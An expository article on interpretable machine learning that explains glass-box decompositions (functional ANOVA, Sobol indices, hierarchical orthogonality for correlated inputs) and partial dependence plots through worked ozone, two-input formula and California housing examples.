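# Glass-box and black-box models in supervised learning: what an explanation must supply beyond prediction

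## Prediction, explanation and the two kinds of model

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning and statistics, a computer fits a rule to examples with known answers and then applies the rule to new cases. Each example pairs inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, with an output, such as whether the patient died within five years. The inputs might also be the pixels of a photograph, and the output the name of the object in it. The fitted rule is called the learned function, written f. A learned function can predict well even when its user has no idea how the output depends on the inputs, which raises the question of what an explanation must add to the predictions.

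### A small example

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalls in *Statistical Modeling* that the US Environmental Protection Agency funded a project in the mid-1970s to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, so that smog alerts could go out earlier. The analysts had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted their formulas to the first five years and kept the last two for testing. The project failed because the final formula raised too many false alarms.

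An invented version with two inputs is enough to show the parts. Let T be today's temperature in degrees above its average, W the wind speed in metres per second above its average, and y tomorrow's ozone in parts per billion. Suppose that fitting to past days gives

f(T, W) = 60 + 2T − 3W − 0.5TW.

On a day that is 5 degrees warmer than average, with wind 2 metres per second below average, the prediction is 60 + 10 + 6 + 5 = 81. If the instruments then record 84, the prediction is off by 3. A loss function L turns such misses into penalties. For numerical outputs the usual penalty is the squared error, here 9; for categories it is commonly 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Learning means searching a class of candidate functions (straight-line formulas, say, or neural networks) for the one with the smallest average loss over the N examples:

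R(f) = (1/N) Σ L(y, f(x)).

A low average loss on those same examples proves little, since a flexible enough function can memorise them. Analysts therefore hold some examples back as a test set, and the average loss there is the test error. If the prediction for a second test day is off by 1, the test error over the two days is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. When the test set is reasonably large, the test error estimates the expected loss on new cases, provided they come from the same source as the old ones.

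### Prediction and information

Breiman pictured nature as a closed box that takes inputs and produces outputs. An analyst may want to forecast the outputs, which Breiman called prediction, or to learn how the box connects inputs to outputs, which he called information. He estimated that 98 percent of statisticians pursued both goals by assuming a formula for the inside of the box and estimating its coefficients. He thought they then forgot that the formula was an assumption. He wrote that when conclusions are drawn from a fitted model, "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism."

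One of Breiman's examples is a study of faculty salaries. A statistician regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance and found a statistically significant coefficient for gender, which readers accepted as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the coefficient is part of a linear formula, and that analysts of the time seldom checked whether a linear formula could have produced the data. He did not argue that the university paid fairly.

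Breiman proposed comparing a model's predictions with what actually happens, and trusting its picture of the world in proportion to the match. This is a good way to rule models out, since we can learn little from one that barely beats a naive guess, but a much weaker way to show that a model's picture is right. The statistician D. R. Cox, in a comment printed with Breiman's paper, pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Accuracy on a test set drawn from the old conditions does not settle such questions.

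Another commentator, Brad Efron, asked what it means for an input to be "important". Breiman conceded in his reply that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

### Importance and dependence

In *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, Bastian and Rabitz (2018) define a black box as any function that assigns an output to each combination of inputs, regardless of its structure. A glass box adds to such a function two sets that prediction alone does not supply. The importance set contains a number for every subset of the inputs, measuring how much that subset matters to the output. The dependence set contains a function for every subset, describing how the output changes with the inputs in it.

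The ozone formula has two inputs, which form four subsets: the empty set, {T}, {W} and {T, W}. If temperature and wind vary independently, the four dependence functions are the terms of the formula, namely the constant 60, 2T, −3W and −0.5TW. (This splitting is called functional ANOVA decomposition, or high dimensional model representation, and it takes more work when the inputs are correlated.) Each term's importance can be measured by its share of the variance of the predictions. If temperature has a standard deviation of 6 degrees and wind has one of 2 metres per second, the temperature, wind and interaction terms have variances of 144, 36 and 36, so their shares are two thirds, one sixth and one sixth.

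Bastian and Rabitz list six questions that the two sets should answer. For the ozone formula the answers are short.

1. *Which inputs matter overall?* Add up every share in which an input takes part. Temperature gets 5/6 and wind 1/3. The total exceeds 1 because the joint term counts for both.
2. *In what proportion?* Divide each figure by that total: 71 percent for temperature, 29 percent for wind.
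3. *Which inputs matter on their own?* Both do, temperature with two thirds of the variance and wind with one sixth.
4. *Which take part in interactions?* Both again, through the joint term, which has the remaining sixth.
5. *How does the output depend on them?* Ozone rises with temperature and falls with wind, and the joint term makes the effect of heat depend on the wind. A degree of warmth adds 3 parts per billion when the wind is 2 metres per second below average and only 1 when it is 2 above.
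6. *Do a few low-order terms suffice?* Dropping the joint term keeps five sixths of the variance. Whether that is enough depends on what the forecast is for.

In practice, the analyst also chooses a threshold below which an input's importance is treated as zero, so even the list of inputs that matter depends partly on that choice.

Temperature accounts for four times as much of the variance as wind, even though its coefficient is 2 and wind's is −3. Coefficients can mislead about importance because they depend on units. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, show a linear rule in which length looks less important than weight when measured in decimetres, but more important when the same lengths are in metres. Shares of variance don't depend on units, but they do depend on the spread of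 the inputs. If the ozone formula is applied to a city where temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree instead of 6, wind's own share rises from 17 to 88 percent, although f has not changed. An importance number therefore always depends on both the function and the population of cases.

The larger difficulty is that a complete glass box needs a term for every subset of the inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty. For the 450 weather variables of the Los Angeles project, the number has 136 digits. A complete glass box of that size is infeasible unless nearly all the terms are negligible, which makes the sixth question very important. Bastian and Rabitz report that terms of at most three inputs are enough in most applications, and they expect this especially of physical systems, whose inputs are meaningful quantities.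 They call this an ansatz, or working assumption, and it needs to be tested in each case.

### Two routes to a glass box

An analyst can restrict the form of the model before fitting it. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024), in *DNAMite*, count a model as a glass box if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. A sum of one curve per input qualifies, because plots of the curves show the whole model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on additive models, calls such complete explanations lossless and also counts linear regression and decision trees as glass boxes. However, the permitted forms may not include a good enough function. Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, denies this for data with noisy outcomes.

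The alternative is to train whatever predicts best and take it apart afterwards. Bastian and Rabitz tried this on a standard test formula with a known decomposition, the Ishigami function:

f(x) = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁,

with each input spread evenly between −π and π. The third input is the instructive one. By itself it has an importance of exactly zero, because its effect flips sign with sin x₁ and averages out, yet jointly with x₁ it accounts for 24 percent of the variance. Bastian and Rabitz trained gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) on 5,000 points and decomposed the result. They recovered 20 percent for the joint term and 4 percent for x₃ alone. A cruder measure, which scores an input by the fraction of samples it handles inside the trees, put x₃ first of the three, although its true overall importance is the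 lowest. With random forests, which average many trees grown independently, the decomposition came out badly, and more trees or more data did not help. So the route can work, but the result describes the trained model, mistakes included, and some models lend themselves to it better than others.

Most explanations computed after training provide less than a full decomposition. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests two popular methods on a glass-box model, whose true ranking of inputs can be read directly from the model. KernelSHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, using a rule from cooperative game theory, while LIME fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of one prediction. The study measured how well each method's ranking agreed with the true one using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when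 two rankings are identical. KernelSHAP's score rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME's stayed near 0.63 however many samples it had, so its error is unlikely to be sampling noise. This suggests that LIME measures something other than the model's own importances.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that any simpler model still needed to explain a black-box model is either unfaithful to it or of unknown faithfulness. If the simpler model matched the original completely, they reason, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. But this argument treats faithfulness as all or nothing. A decomposition that captures 99 percent of a function's variance has a known error, which is tolerable for many purposes.

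Kovalerchuk and colleagues treat "glass box" and "white box" as synonyms, and note that writers use "interpretable", "explainable", "intelligible" and several other words interchangeably. Afroogh and colleagues add that opacity depends on the observer, so the same model can be a glass box to its developer and a black box to a doctor. Here, a *black box* is a model used only to assign outputs to inputs, whose form does not show which inputs matter or how. A *glass box* is a model whose form shows which inputs matter and how. An explanation computed for an already trained model, including a decomposition of it, is *post-hoc*. If someone then predicts with the decomposed terms instead of the original model, those terms are themselves a glass box.

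### What an explanation is about

Suppose the ozone records also include the number of swimmers on the beaches, which the formula f does not use. Ozone and swimmer numbers both rise on hot days, so the count predicts ozone. Whether the count is important depends on whether the question is about the function, the predictive content of the data, or causes in the world. The count is not important to f, because changing it leaves the prediction the same. It is important in the data, because it would help a forecaster who had no thermometer. It is not a cause of ozone, because closing the beaches would not lower ozone levels.

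Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that explaining a model can give a different result from explaining the data. They trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then divided credit for the predictions among the variables in two ways. A calculation that breaks the correlations between variables gave body mass index no credit, because the model does not use it. A calculation that keeps the correlations did give it credit, because body mass index carries information about the inputs that the model does use. Chen and colleagues defend both calculations. Someone who wants to know what the model responds to should use the first, while someone looking for traces of a sensitive attribute that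 the developers excluded has reason to use the second.

Causes are further off. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, reserves the word "explain" for them, and gives a reason why the best predictor can be a poor guide. With squared loss, the expected error on a new case is a sum of three parts:

noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Bias is the error from using the wrong form of function, and estimation variance is the error from fitting that function to a limited sample. Someone who wants the true mechanism tries to minimise bias, while someone who wants good predictions minimises the sum of the two. Omitting a real but weak cause may improve predictions, because it adds a little bias but avoids estimating one more coefficient from scarce data. Whether an accurate model includes an input therefore doesn't prove whether that input has an effect in the world. Rudin notes, for example,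 that past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them.

A better algorithm does not close the gap either. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, ranks questions on a ladder, from association through intervention to what would have happened otherwise, and holds that nobody can answer a question on one rung with information only from the rungs below. Predicting a policy's effects therefore requires experiments or assumptions that stand in for them. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how applied researchers compute the effect of an input on a model's *predicted* outcome and then report it as an effect on the outcome itself, which turns a finding about the model into a claim about the world.

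Bastian and Rabitz claim that importance and dependence supply the information "necessary and sufficient" to interpret a model's output in terms of its inputs. Sufficiency is well supported as a claim about the function, because the full set of dependence functions adds up to f exactly, though with hundreds of inputs no person could read it all. Necessity is more doubtful. When importance means a share of variance, anyone who has the dependence functions and the distribution of the inputs can calculate it, so the importance set adds no information. A person can also follow one branch of a short decision tree to its prediction without consulting either set. The nine cases that follow test the claim, starting with a formula small enough to decompose by hand and ending with models that take thousands of pixels or words as input.

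## A formula with two correlated inputs

The ozone formula split neatly into terms because the calculation treated temperature and wind as independent. If hot days tend to be calm, temperature carries information about wind, and an analyst has to decide which term gets the credit for what the two share. Bastian and Rabitz work this problem out exactly for formulas with two inputs and a product term. The simplest version is

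f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂,

where each input follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and the two inputs have correlation r.

### Independent inputs

When r = 0, the functional ANOVA decomposition needs only averaging and subtracting.

1. Average f over both inputs. Everything except the 1 averages to zero, so the constant is f₀ = 1.
2. Hold x₁ fixed and average over x₂, which gives 1 + x₁. Subtracting the constant leaves the main effect f₁ = x₁. In the same way, f₂ = x₂.
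3. Subtract these three terms from f. What remains is the interaction, f₁₂ = x₁x₂.

The method is the same with more inputs. The term for each group of inputs is the formula's average over all the other inputs, minus the terms for every smaller group within it.

The three varying terms each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of 3, and each term contributes one third. They are uncorrelated because each averages to zero over any one of its inputs, whatever the value of the other. At x₁ = 5, for example, the interaction is 5x₂, which is as often positive as negative.

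### Why averaging fails when inputs are correlated

Now let r = 0.5. "Average over x₂" can mean two things. *Marginal* averaging uses all values of x₂ in their usual proportions, whatever x₁ is. *Conditional* averaging uses only the values of x₂ that occur together with the chosen x₁. The two agree when the inputs are independent.

Conditional averaging counts some effects twice. Among cases with a given x₁, the average of x₂ is rx₁, so the average of the product is rx₁². The average of f is therefore 1 + (1 + r)x₁ + rx₁². The overall mean of f is now 1 + r, because the product of two correlated inputs averages r, and subtracting that mean leaves

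(1 + r)x₁ + r(x₁² − 1).

At r = 0.5 the slope of the linear part is 1.5, although the coefficient of x₁ in the formula is 1. The extra 0.5 is the effect of x₂, which tends to be high when x₁ is high. The curve for x₂ likewise includes part of the effect of x₁, so the leftover "interaction" has to contain −0.5x₁ and −0.5x₂ to cancel the excess. At r = 1, where the inputs are identical, each curve contains the entire variation of f, and the leftover is minus that variation, which cancels the double counting.

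Marginal averaging still returns x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, whatever the correlation, and these add up to f (with the constant 1). Its fault is that x₁x₂ is no longer a pure interaction when the inputs are correlated. Someone who knows only x₁ can partly predict x₁x₂, since it averages 0.5x₁² for a given x₁. Some of what the method attributes to the two inputs jointly is therefore available from either one alone.

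### Hierarchical orthogonality

Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero. For independent inputs, all the terms of the decomposition are orthogonal to one another. This condition is too strict for correlated inputs, because x₁ and x₂ themselves are not orthogonal. *Hierarchical orthogonality* is a weaker condition, under which the term for a group of inputs must be orthogonal to every function of any smaller group inside it. Here f₁₂ must be orthogonal to every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone. Equivalently, f₁₂ must average to zero at each fixed value of either input. The main effects must average to zero overall, but they may be correlated with each other.

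To find the terms, take the conditional average of f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂ at a fixed x₁. The interaction drops out, and after subtracting the constant we have

f₁(x₁) + E[f₂(x₂) | x₁] = (1 + r)x₁ + r(x₁² − 1),

where E[· | x₁] is the average among cases with that x₁. This equation for f₁ contains f₂, and the matching equation for f₂ contains f₁, so an analyst has to solve them together. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) derives the same kind of coupled system for any number of inputs. With independent inputs the coupling disappears, which is why the terms can then come one after another.

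Since the right-hand side has a linear and a quadratic part, try f₁ = αx₁ + a(x₁² − 1), with the same form for f₂ by symmetry. For standard normal inputs, x₂ averages rx₁ at a given x₁, and x₂² − 1 averages r²(x₁² − 1). Matching the linear parts gives α(1 + r) = 1 + r, so α = 1. Matching the quadratic parts gives a(1 + r²) = r. The result is

f₁(x₁) = x₁ + [r/(1 + r²)](x₁² − 1),

with the same curve for x₂, and

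f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − [r/(1 + r²)](x₁² + x₂²) + r(1 − r²)/(1 + r²).

The slope of the linear part is back to 1, so the double counting is gone. The main effect has also gained a squared term, which does not appear in f and comes from the product x₁x₂. When the inputs usually have the same sign, this product tends to be large whenever x₁ is far from zero in either direction, so a function of x₁ alone can predict part of it. Hierarchical orthogonality moves that part out of the interaction and into the main effects. At r = 0.5 the squared term has a coefficient of 0.4.

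The variance of f is 3 + 2r + r², which is 4.25 at r = 0.5. The interaction has variance (1 − r²)²/(1 + r²) = 0.45, or about 10.6 percent of the total, and the two main effects together account for the other 89.4 percent. The product term in the formula is unchanged, but the correlation has reduced the interaction's share of the variance from a third to about a tenth.

As r approaches 1, the interaction vanishes, which makes sense because two copies of the same number cannot interact. The two inputs merge into a single x, the formula becomes 1 + 2x + x², and each main effect becomes x + (x² − 1)/2, which is half of the variation.

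### Structural and correlative shares

Because the main effects are correlated, their variances no longer add up to the variance of their sum. Genyuan Li and Herschel Rabitz proposed in 2012 to split each term's share into two parts:

structural share of f₁ = Var(f₁) / Var(f),

correlative share of f₁ = (sum of the covariances of f₁ with all the other terms) / Var(f).

A term's total share is the sum of its two parts, and the total shares of all terms add up to 1. In the example, the interaction's correlative share is always zero because the interaction is orthogonal to f₁ and f₂, the only other terms.

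| Correlation r | Variance of f | Structural share, each input | Correlative share, each input | Total share, each input | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 58.7% | −18.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 0 | 3 | 33.3% | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 31.1% | 13.6% | 44.7% | 10.6% |
| approaching 1 | 6 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

A negative correlative share means that an input's effect tends to offset the effects of other inputs. At r = −0.5, a high x₁ usually comes with a low x₂, so the two main effects partly cancel and f varies less than it would with independent inputs.

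An input's structural and correlative shares can cancel completely. The simpler function x₁ + 2x₂ with r = −0.5 has variance 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. The structural share of x₁ is 1/3 and its correlative share is −1/3, so its total share is zero, even though the function uses it. With 3x₂ in place of 2x₂, the total share of x₁ is negative, about −7 percent. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013), in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, interpret the structural part as an input's full contribution and the correlative part as compensation through the other terms, but concede that the interpretation "is not obvious". An analyst who ranked inputs by total share alone would discard x₁ here, so a ranking needs both parts.

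### What marginal and conditional averaging are for

Functional ANOVA, marginal averaging and conditional averaging each give a curve for x₁, and the three curves are the same when r = 0. The percentages below are the variance of the two inputs' curves added together, as a share of the variance of f.

| Method | Curve for x₁ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA | x₁ + [r/(1 + r²)](x₁² − 1) | 67% | 89% | 100% |
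| Marginal averaging | x₁ | 67% | 71% | 67% |
| Conditional averaging | (1 + r)x₁ + r(x₁² − 1) | 67% | 188% | 400% |

The marginal row differs from the figures Bastian and Rabitz print, which are 133 percent at r = 1 and 200 percent at r = −1. Their table has two errors. Its caption gives the inputs a mean of 1, but its formulas hold for a mean of 0. Its marginal entries also do not follow from the marginal curve, which is x₁ and has variance 1 at every correlation. They instead match the average square of x₁ − r, which is 1 + r². The correct expression is 2(1 + r)/(3 + 2r + r²), which is two thirds at r = 1 and zero at r = −1.

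The correction affects two of their conclusions. They hold that only functional ANOVA preserves the variance, but in this example the marginal terms also preserve it once the product term is included. Their remaining argument against marginal averaging is that, at r = 1, it still assigns a third of the variance to an interaction between an input and its own copy. They also offer a rule of thumb that marginal averaging is accurate for correlations below roughly 0.3, which seems to be based on the error. At r = 0.3, their printed formula gives the main effects 80 percent of the variance, close to the 79 percent from functional ANOVA, but the corrected figure is 70 percent.

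The 400 percent for conditional averaging comes from wrongly adding the two curves as if they were separate contributions. Each curve is correct by itself. When the inputs are identical, either input predicts f perfectly, so each curve has 100 percent of the variance.

The marginal curve shows the model's average output when someone sets x₁ to a new value and leaves x₂ alone, so that x₂ keeps its usual distribution. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends marginal averaging on these causal grounds. The argument concerns only the effect of the model's inputs on its output, not causes in the world. The conditional curve shows the output to expect when only x₁ is known. This is why body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not use it. If f were x₁, the conditional curve for x₂ would be rx₂, while the marginal curve would be flat.

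Functional ANOVA combines features of both. It takes the correlation into account but attributes nothing to x₂ when f = x₁. Setting the main effect of x₁ to x₁ itself and every other term to zero meets all the conditions, and this is the only solution when the decomposition is unique.

Chen and colleagues tested the two averages on a problem where the data matter more than the model. They used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso model, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the credit each method gave them. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 true genes. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional averaging gives the dropped genes some credit. However, an elastic net, a related regression that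 shares its coefficients among correlated inputs, spread the credit even with marginal averaging. Some of conditional averaging's advantage therefore came from compensating for the lasso's tendency to drop correlated genes.

Marginal averaging has a practical weakness with a fitted model that it does not have with a formula. At r = 0.9, the gap between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Pairing values of x₁ and x₂ at random puts about a third of the pairs further apart than 99.7 percent of the real ones. A formula has a definite value at such points, but a trained model must extrapolate. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) adds that some of the combinations may be physically impossible. When Bastian and Rabitz trained boosted trees on data from the formula, the estimated marginal curve agreed with the exact one at r = 0 but departed from it under strong correlation. They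 suspected a bias in the tree algorithm, though extrapolation could produce the same difference.

Conditional averaging avoids impossible combinations but requires estimating how the inputs vary together, which *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes as challenging with many inputs. The paper recommends marginal methods for auditing and debugging a model. This seems right for a model whose behaviour is known across the whole range of inputs. The partial dependence plots common in applied work are marginal averages.

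### From Hoeffding to Hooker

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition for independent inputs in 1948, while studying statistics computed from random samples. The one-input terms became a standard tool for proving that such statistics approach a normal distribution. In 1990 Ilya Sobol used the variances of the terms to measure how sensitive a mathematical model is to its inputs, and the resulting shares of the variance are called Sobol indices. Rabitz and Omer Alis set out a general version in 1999, called high dimensional model representation, to approximate complicated systems with terms that each involve only a few inputs.

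The theory for dependent inputs developed separately. According to *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), Charles Stone already used hierarchical orthogonality in his 1994 research on fitting functions with splines (smoothly joined pieces of polynomials). Giles Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem in 2007. The task is to find, among all sets of terms that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, the set whose sum is closest to f. Closeness is measured by the average squared difference under the actual distribution of the inputs, so common combinations count for more than rare ones. When the theory's conditions hold, the terms add up to f exactly.

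### When the decomposition exists and is unique

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that exactly one such decomposition exists if the inputs are not too strongly dependent. Their condition is that, however the inputs are split into two groups, the joint density at every point is at least a fixed fraction M > 0 of what it would be if the groups were independent. In effect, no combination of individually plausible values may become arbitrarily rare.

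Correlated normal inputs do not meet this condition. At r = 0.5, the point (2, −2) has about 2 percent of the density it would have under independence, and the point (3, −3) has about 0.01 percent. The ratio keeps falling further out, so no fixed M satisfies the condition. The theorem therefore does not cover the formula solved above. That formula still has a solution, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

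Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, replace it with two milder conditions. One excludes perfect dependence, in which some inputs determine others exactly. The other limits how strongly functions of different groups of inputs can be correlated. For two inputs, the highest correlation between any function of x₁ and any function of x₂ must be below 1. For a normal pair this maximum is |r|, so the theorem covers the example at every correlation except 1 and −1.

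At r = 1, the solution is no longer unique. The varying part of f is 2x + x² − 1, and an analyst can assign all of it to x₁, all to x₂, or any mixture, because the two inputs are always equal. The equal split in the table is the limit of the unique solutions as r approaches 1 from below, but the data at r = 1 provide no basis for choosing it over other splits.

### An explicit solution, and data with gaps

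Knowing that a solution exists does not make it easy to compute. In the normal example, it helped that conditional averages of polynomials are again polynomials. Ferrere and colleagues found building blocks that work for a much wider class of distributions. They assume that every input lies between −1 and 1 and that the joint density stays between two positive constants. For a group of inputs S, a building block is, apart from a constant factor,

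(product of one Legendre polynomial for each input in S) / p_S(x_S),

where p_S is the joint density of the inputs in S. Legendre polynomials are a standard family, beginning with x and (3x² − 1)/2, whose integral from −1 to 1 is zero.

Dividing by the density makes the blocks hierarchically orthogonal. When a block for x₁ and x₂ is multiplied by any function of x₁ alone, the average of the product is zero. Averaging means multiplying by the density and integrating, so the density cancels the one in the denominator and leaves an expression containing an unweighted integral of a Legendre polynomial in x₂, which is zero. The same argument works for any group of inputs and any smaller group inside it. Ferrere and colleagues prove that every function with finite variance is a unique sum of such blocks, and that small changes in the function cause only small changes in the coefficients. The sum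 of the blocks for S is the term for S in the functional ANOVA. An analyst who can estimate the densities can therefore find the mutually consistent terms by regression on known functions.

They tried a simple version on neural networks, boosted trees and additive models fitted to six data sets with between 8 and 81 inputs. Terms with one or two inputs accounted for at least 85 percent of the variance in every model's predictions. This supports the working assumption that low-order terms are usually enough, at least for ordinary tabular data. The authors leave open how quickly the estimates improve with more data. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls computing the decomposition "a difficult and open problem" in practice, and uses the TreeHFD algorithm to estimate it for ensembles of decision trees from a sample of data.

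The problem of uniqueness is clearer with categorical inputs, such as colour or blood group. An earlier paper, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), gave similar building blocks for these inputs, with probabilities in place of densities. The decomposition is unique if every combination of categories can occur, but there may be many valid decompositions if some combinations cannot.

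Suppose two yes-or-no inputs occur in only three of their four combinations. Describing a function on three points takes three numbers, and a constant and two main effects already provide them. An interaction would add a fourth number, so an analyst can include one or leave it out without changing the predictions for those three combinations. Real data sets usually cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations. One data set on mushrooms has 22 inputs and about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, but contains only 8,124 of them.

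Ferrere and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding building blocks one at a time, starting with those that involve the fewest inputs and skipping any that the earlier ones already reproduce. This favours simple explanations, but the order of the inputs can determine which inputs receive a term. In one of their tests, the function depends on the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and x₃ always equals x₂. The procedure reaches x₂ first and gives x₃ no term, although the function uses x₃. If the columns had been in the opposite order, x₂ would have received no term. The researchers attribute the ambiguity to the geometry of the data, not to their method, and expect it to affect any additive explanation of sparse categorical data.

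The same tests show that low-order terms can explain very little of a model's variance. For a model trained to classify poker hands, the main effects explain 0.3 percent. Whether a hand contains a pair or a flush depends on the combination of cards, and can hardly be predicted from any single card.

### Does the decomposition describe f?

The functional ANOVA of 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ changes with r, even though the formula itself does not. A critic could reasonably object that such an explanation mixes f with facts about the inputs, and that someone who asks how the model works wants only f.

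The squared term supports the objection. At r = 0.5 and x₁ = 2, the main effect has a slope of 2.6. The true slope of f with x₂ held fixed is 1 + x₂. This averages 2 among cases with x₁ = 2, where the mean of x₂ is 1, and it averages 1 across the whole population. Anyone who read the main effect as the result of raising x₁ would overestimate that result compared with either average. The marginal terms are also more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the model multiplies its inputs, because they include x₁x₂ unchanged.

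Marginal averaging also depends on the distribution of the inputs, not only on f. If x₂ had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the marginal curve for x₁ would have a slope of 2, even with independent inputs. Bastian and Rabitz also consider an importance measure based on the average squared slope of f. In the example, this measure is the same for every r but also changes with the mean of x₂. Any method that summarises the effect of one input by averaging over another depends on which values the other takes. To avoid this, an analyst would have to state the full formula or give the effect of x₁ at one chosen value of x₂.

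The decomposition also loses no information about f. For every r between −1 and 1, its four terms add up to f at every point, so the correlation changes only how f is divided among them. This is not guaranteed when some combinations of inputs never occur, because the terms then need to match f only on the combinations that do.

A more serious difficulty is that the function and the distribution together still do not determine the terms. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice, and that other rules would lead to other decompositions. There are good reasons for this choice. It excludes from an interaction anything that fewer inputs could supply, gives no credit to unused inputs when the solution is unique, and reduces to Hoeffding's decomposition when the inputs are independent. But it is still a convention, and someone with a different purpose may prefer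 another.

Importance and dependence are therefore sufficient to interpret a model only if they come with a description of the population and of the rule used to divide the function.

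## House prices in California: how a prediction changes with each input

The California housing data set describes 20,640 districts, each a small area from the 1990 US census. The output is the district's median house value. The eight inputs are median income, median house age, the average numbers of rooms, bedrooms and occupants per household, population, latitude and longitude. Nobody knows a true formula for these prices, so an analyst has only the data and a fitted model to work with.

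The black box here is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts districts with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether median income exceeds some threshold, and predicts the same value for all districts in the same group. A boosted ensemble adds up the predictions of many small trees. Such ensembles predict house values well. One trained on these data in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) accounts for 83 percent of the variance. But Bastian and Rabitz used 15,000 trees for the same task, and no one could find a pattern in prices by reading that many.

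### Partial dependence on a toy table

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001, and it is still the most popular way to draw the effect of one input. The partial dependence on an input at the value v is the average prediction when every case gets the value v for that input and keeps its other inputs:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, other inputs of case i).

This is the marginal averaging of the previous section, with the data standing in for the distribution.

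This example uses four invented districts, each in a different city, and a small decision tree that predicts house values in thousands of dollars. The tree predicts 300 for districts west of longitude −121 degrees. For the others, it predicts 200 below latitude 35 degrees and 100 above it.

| District | Latitude | Longitude | Prediction | Prediction at latitude 32.7 | Prediction at latitude 37.8 |
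|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 32.7 | −117.2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Los Angeles | 34.1 | −118.2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Fresno | 36.7 | −119.8 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| San Francisco | 37.8 | −122.4 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Average | | | 200 | 225 | 150 |

1. Choose a latitude, such as San Diego's 32.7.
2. Give all four districts that latitude, but leave their longitudes alone.
3. Run the tree on the altered districts. It predicts 200, 200, 200 and 300.
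4. Average the four predictions, which gives 225.
5. Repeat for other latitudes. At San Francisco's 37.8, the average is 150.

The curve therefore falls by 75 from south to north, which suggests that houses are cheaper in the north when longitude stays the same.

### Districts in the sea

California runs from northwest to southeast, so its northern districts also tend to lie further west. Changing a district's latitude but not its longitude can therefore move it out of the state. The San Francisco, Fresno and Los Angeles districts would be in the Pacific Ocean at San Diego's latitude, and the Los Angeles and San Diego districts would be in Nevada at San Francisco's. The training data contain no houses in these places, but the model's predictions for them count as much in the average as any others.

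A second tree shows why this matters. It checks latitude first and predicts 200 for everything below 35 degrees. Above 35 degrees, it predicts 300 west of −121 and 100 east of it. It makes the same predictions as the first tree for the four real districts, but it predicts 200 instead of 300 for a San Francisco district moved to San Diego's latitude. Its partial dependence at that latitude is therefore 200, not 225. The curve falls by 50 instead of 75, and no data on real houses could show which figure is right.

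Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, found the same problem in models that predict very well. The data were 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the output x₁ + x₂² plus a little noise. Small neural networks fitted to such data explained 96.5 to 97.5 percent of the variance in cross-validation, about as much as the noise allows. But over 50 repetitions with fresh data, many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. High accuracy on realistic cases therefore does not guarantee that a partial dependence curve is right, because the curve also depends on the model's predictions for unrealistic cases.

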